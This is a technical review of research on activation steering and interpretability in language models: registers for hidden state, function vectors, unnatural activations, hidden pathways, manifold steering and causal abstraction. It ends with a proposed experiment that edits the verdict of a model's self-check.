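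In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state consists of two visible bits and a hidden bit. Each move flips one visible bit, so the visible bits do not depend on the order of the moves, but the hidden bit does. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, which have different rules for the hidden bit and are named after the mathematical groups that define them.

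The edit takes place at layer 12, at the token where the model has just written the current hidden bit:

h′ = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s)).

Here μ(s) is the average activation in state s, and s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit reversed. Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues estimated this subspace, which they call the register, from separate examples. The written token is unchanged, so the text and the register no longer match.

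| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next hidden bit follows the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same for control edits outside the register | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Move-swap: lead of the actual move over another move | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Conflicting continuation: follows the current move | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Conflicting continuation: follows the copied trace | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The controls in the second row may be weak. Shih and colleagues say they have as many dimensions as the register edit, but do not mention their length. If a control keeps only the part of the same difference that lies in 16 random dimensions out of 3,584, it retains about 7% of the difference's length.

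The other two tests do not depend on those controls. In the move-swap test, the edited state stays the same and the next move changes. The researchers looked only at cases where the two moves require different hidden bits. A lead of 0.57 means the model wrote the bit for the actual move in about 79% of cases and the bit for the other move in about 21%. An edit that pushed toward a fixed bit could not produce this lead, because the right bit changes with the move.

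The conflicting-continuation test checks whether the edit also carries over a ready-made next bit along with the state. The researchers copied the activation from a single real trace in state s̃ whose own next bit was wrong for the current move. The model mostly computed the new bit instead of using the one from the copied trace.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave even clearer results, with agreement of 0.93 and 0.94. The original Qwen model and a version fine-tuned only on the final answers stayed at chance, so the register came from training the model to write out intermediate states.

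Shih and colleagues also looked for the connections that carry information from the register to the next state. In Q8, blocking one connection, through which attention at layer 22 reads the edited token, removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, the strongest single connection accounted for only 24% of the effect, and a fixed set of four accounted for 69%. The register has only one effective dimension in Q8 and two in D8, so even a simple stored value can affect the next state through several connections.

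When the model wrote its own traces, the edit still changed the next state in 66% of Q8 cases and 90% of D8 cases, and the final answer agreed with the edited state in 72% and 85%. But the later steps add little evidence about the register, because once the model has written the new state, it can continue from its own text.

These results are the best evidence here for the last claim in the table, but they come from a narrow task with a fixed format. A model that reasons in ordinary prose may not store its intermediate results in one place.

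### Steering vectors at natural strength

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector. Researchers make one by finding the attention heads whose outputs most help a model with a task and averaging those outputs over many correct prompts. In the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples. At most 13% of its squared length lay inside the register, so it worked mainly through other directions at that layer, even though its effect on the output resembled that of a weaker register edit.

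The next experiment compared function vectors with the activations that models produce naturally. Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish, and Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense. Each prompt began with ten worked examples. A shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words, so the examples no longer showed the task. The researchers tried to restore the right answer with edits at the last token of the shuffled prompt.

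As a reference, they replaced that token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. This made the models choose the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table shows how much each edit changed the right answer's lead, as a share of the change from this full replacement.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
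| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, both the vectors and the natural activation itself had almost no effect. Successful steering at this layer therefore did not recreate the activation that the correct prompt produces.

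The choice of layer probably explains part of this. The edits were at layers 7 and 8, but all the heads that supply the function vectors are in layer 13 or later. At layers 7 and 8, the last token may not yet contain much information about the task, so there would be little to copy and the natural change would be small. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may build the task state in later layers. Repeating the comparison just after the function-vector heads would test this explanation.

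The last three rows of the table concern specificity. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task worked. In Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the right one, although a random direction did much worse. The two experiments also differed in task, layer and strength, so these results don't establish a general difference between Llama and Qwen.

Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and then subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own, the effect would have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors they tested, subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came at a late layer, from about layer 18 in Llama and 22 in Qwen.

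Steering experiments on reasoning traces could report how much a feature affects behavior at its natural strengths. Suppose a model starts a check 40% of the time at points where a feature is strong and 10% of the time at similar points where it is weak. If copying the strong value into the points where it is weak raises the rate from 10% to 16%, the feature accounts for 6 of the 30 percentage points of difference. Che and Li made this kind of comparison for familiar names and found that a feature with a large effect under steering explained almost none of the natural difference. No one has yet made this comparison for Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction, which they caution models may use less than steering does.

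### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering almost always creates an activation that no prompt could produce, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under mild assumptions in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context window can take only finitely many prompts, so it can produce only finitely many activations at any layer. These activations are isolated points in a space with thousands of continuous dimensions, so adding a vector to one almost never produces another.

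In the proof, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the natural activation for another as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which it is not zero, which rules out the first case. The result also covers difference-of-means vectors. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes the steered activation equal another prompt's activation at one token, the two runs almost surely differ at the next.

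In three models with about one billion parameters or fewer, the researchers used a search procedure to recover prompts from their activations. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token when the activations had been steered. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones mostly belonged to the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour when run.

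The theorem sets a very strict standard. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would also create an activation that no prompt produces, although nobody would expect it to change the model's behaviour. Copying a single feature from another run usually creates such an activation too. The practical question is whether a prompt produces an activation close enough for later layers to respond in the same way, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

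*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless unnatural edits from misleading ones. An edit is harmless for most purposes if its unnatural part has no effect on later layers. It is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Their example is a small circuit that reads four numbers and assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. Natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One of the circuit's three units computes

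max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero for all four inputs. Adding the difference of means to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now has a value of 0.5, the other two are at zero, and the circuit answers "A". The steering worked, but only through a unit that no natural input activates.

For the second B input, the same vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The silent unit now stays at zero, and the answer "A" comes from a unit that is also active for one of the natural A inputs. Both edited activations are unnatural, but the second works through an ordinary pathway. A defender of steering can therefore reply that an unnatural edit may still reveal how the model normally works.

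### Testing whether the pathway is real

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to test how to tell the two cases apart. The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. After each successful intervention, the researchers switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

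The distance between an edited activation and natural ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention had worked through a genuine or a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen ranked successful interventions by their distance to the nearest natural activation. A success through a planted pathway ranked as more unusual than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Interventions that worked through the wrong pathway thus tended to look slightly more natural. This supports the defender's reply, because an unnatural activation doesn't in itself indicate the wrong mechanism.

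A better method is to test what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen forced every later MLP neuron they examined back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well (0.82 to 1.00 on the same scale) when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It often did little better than chance when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

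In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal ranges. For difference-of-means edits, some of them five times the natural length, the rate was at most 0.2%. These results are encouraging for moderate steering, but the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations, so such pathways could be common in ordinary models and go undetected. Liu and Chen's experiments also used single-word decisions and far shorter edits than those 26 or 77 times as long as the natural change.

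The method would be fairly easy to apply to "wait". An experimenter could record each later neuron's range of activity at points where the model naturally writes the word, then steer the model while keeping the neurons within those ranges. If the model still writes "Wait", the steering does not need to push any single later neuron outside its normal range.

### Steering along a curve

Another response is to keep the edited activation close to natural ones from the start. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tried this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop, with the days in order. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages and steered along it.

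Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line, which cuts across the loop of days. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the line between them would be only about a fifth of the radius from the centre. Natural answers don't produce activations there. As the straight line crossed this region, the model's probability jumped between non-adjacent days or went to unrelated words. Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday.

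Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered outputs were from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total distance was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For people's ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. They also searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, and the paths they found were closer to the curve than the straight line was. Most of these experiments edited the activation at layer 28 of 32, where it is already close to the output, which makes the match less surprising.

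This method needs a set of values with a known order. A model either starts a check or doesn't, which gives only two values and no obvious curve to follow. Confidence is more suitable. Cheng and colleagues had models rate it from 0 to 9, so researchers could fit a curve through the average activation for each rating. If backtracking became steadily rarer as they steered the model along the curve, they would know that the effect does not require activations far from natural ones. They would still not know whether the model relies on confidence when nobody steers it.

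### Why several directions can control one behaviour

In the earlier two-number example, the gradient for the probability of "wait" was (0.01, 0.02). Adding (0, 1) to the activation raises the probability by about 0.02. Adding (2, 0), which is perpendicular to (0, 1), has the same effect, and so does adding (4, −1), which points partly away from it. For small edits, only the component along the gradient affects this one probability.

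Real activations allow far more steering vectors with the same effect. Each activation in the Qwen model with the register has 3,584 numbers, so 3,583 independent directions leave any single probability unchanged to a first approximation. Adding any of them to a steering vector gives another vector that works equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for a model's whole output. They write the effect of a steering vector v as Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes from the activation to the token scores. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot identify one direction as the model's representation of a concept.

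Their main experiment supports this only modestly. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found little change in the outputs. A vector of length 1 may be small next to the steering vector, so the outputs could have stayed much the same even if only one direction were effective. Luo and colleagues' finding that different directions have strongly overlapping effects is better evidence.

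Two directions can also control the same behaviour because they act at different stages. This may be true of Cheng and colleagues' confidence and commitment directions, which had very different effects on stated confidence but nearly the same effect on backtracking. Each additional measure rules out some alternative explanations. Showing that a direction represents a failed check therefore requires evidence from several consequences of a failed check, not just how often the model writes "Wait".

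### What causal abstraction would require

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes what happens inside a network. The simple model has a few variables and rules that connect them. Researchers match each variable to a part of the activation, then test the match with interchange interventions. As Grant and colleagues explain, these patch the value of one variable from a source run into a target run. For a variable stored along a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

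h′ = h_target + ((h_source − h_target) · v) v.

If the target is (3, 4), the source is (2, 1) and v = (0, 1), the swap gives (3, 1). The simple model predicts what the network should do after the swap, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

Applying this to a "double-checking" feature first requires saying which variable it represents. One candidate is the decision to start a check. Another is the verdict, which records whether the check succeeded. A simple model of the verdict could have these rules:

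- The verdict is "holds" if the recomputed result equals the proposed answer, and "fails" otherwise.
- After "holds", the model keeps the answer. After "fails", it looks for another.

A feature that represents the verdict has to fit both rules. Changing the recomputed result inside the model should change the feature, and changing the feature should alter the next step without altering the recomputed result. Copying the "fails" value from a problem about primes into a problem about lunch money should make the model revise its answer without introducing anything about primes. The same direction should also work across problems and phrasings. A feature that only makes the model write "Wait" would fail most of these tests, although it might pass as a variable in a much simpler model of the computation, whose only rule is that the feature produces the word.

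A match can have high interchange accuracy and still be wrong. Researchers often train the match between variables and activations, and training can find the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen trained directions in models with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their ranges. On the pronoun task, these pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successes. Grant and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear match can fit any causal model to a network. Matches are therefore more convincing when they are simple and have been tested on new problems.

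### Editing the verdict of a check

A register-style test of double-checking would change the stored verdict on an answer and check whether later steps follow the new verdict. The CountDown model that Lee and colleagues trained is a convenient first test case because it marks every attempt with "not" or "this works". At the verdict token, the experimenter would leave the text unchanged but replace the part of the activation that separates the two verdicts with its average value for the other verdict. If later computation uses the stored verdict, the model should keep searching after a solution it has marked as correct and stop after an attempt it has marked as wrong.

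This first step would not be enough, because an edit that makes another attempt more likely could have the same effect. The equivalent of a move-swap is to keep the edit and change what the verdict is for. The table shows what should happen when the experimenter changes the verdict on a correct answer from "holds" to "fails".

| What the model has to do next | If the edit changes the verdict | If the edit only promotes doubt |
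|---|---|---|
| Continue with the problem | Looks for another answer | Writes "Wait", and may look for another answer |
| Write A if the check succeeded, B if it failed | B | A, perhaps after some hedging |
| Write B if the check succeeded, A if it failed | A | B, perhaps after some hedging |

The CountDown model would need further training to follow the last two instructions, but a general reasoning model might not. To test conflicting continuations, the experimenter could take the "fails" value from a trace under the second instruction, where the model then wrote B, and insert it under the third. If the model uses the verdict, it should write A.

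At the verdict token, the activation also represents the word itself, so editing it might only make later layers misread "this" as "not". Shih and colleagues' register has the same limitation. The experimenter could instead edit the activation just after the recomputed result and replace the written verdict with a neutral sentence such as "I have now compared the two results." But the numbers would still be in the text, so the model could compare them again and recover the original verdict. To prevent this, the experimenter could block attention from later tokens to those numbers, both in runs with the edit and in runs without it.

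Such a test could also show whether checks that never change an answer have a function. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 apparent checking steps in 314 cases, and the model's leading answer did not change during any of them. The paper takes this as a sign that no real checking took place, but a real check that passes would also leave the answer unchanged. Editing the verdict to "fails" would supply the case missing from these traces. If the model then revises its answer, the check could have mattered even though it happened to confirm the answer. If the model keeps its answer, the check may have had no effect on it, or the verdict may be stored across several tokens and layers. Patching in the activations of the whole check from a matched trace in which it fails, with the text still unchanged, would help separate these two explanations.
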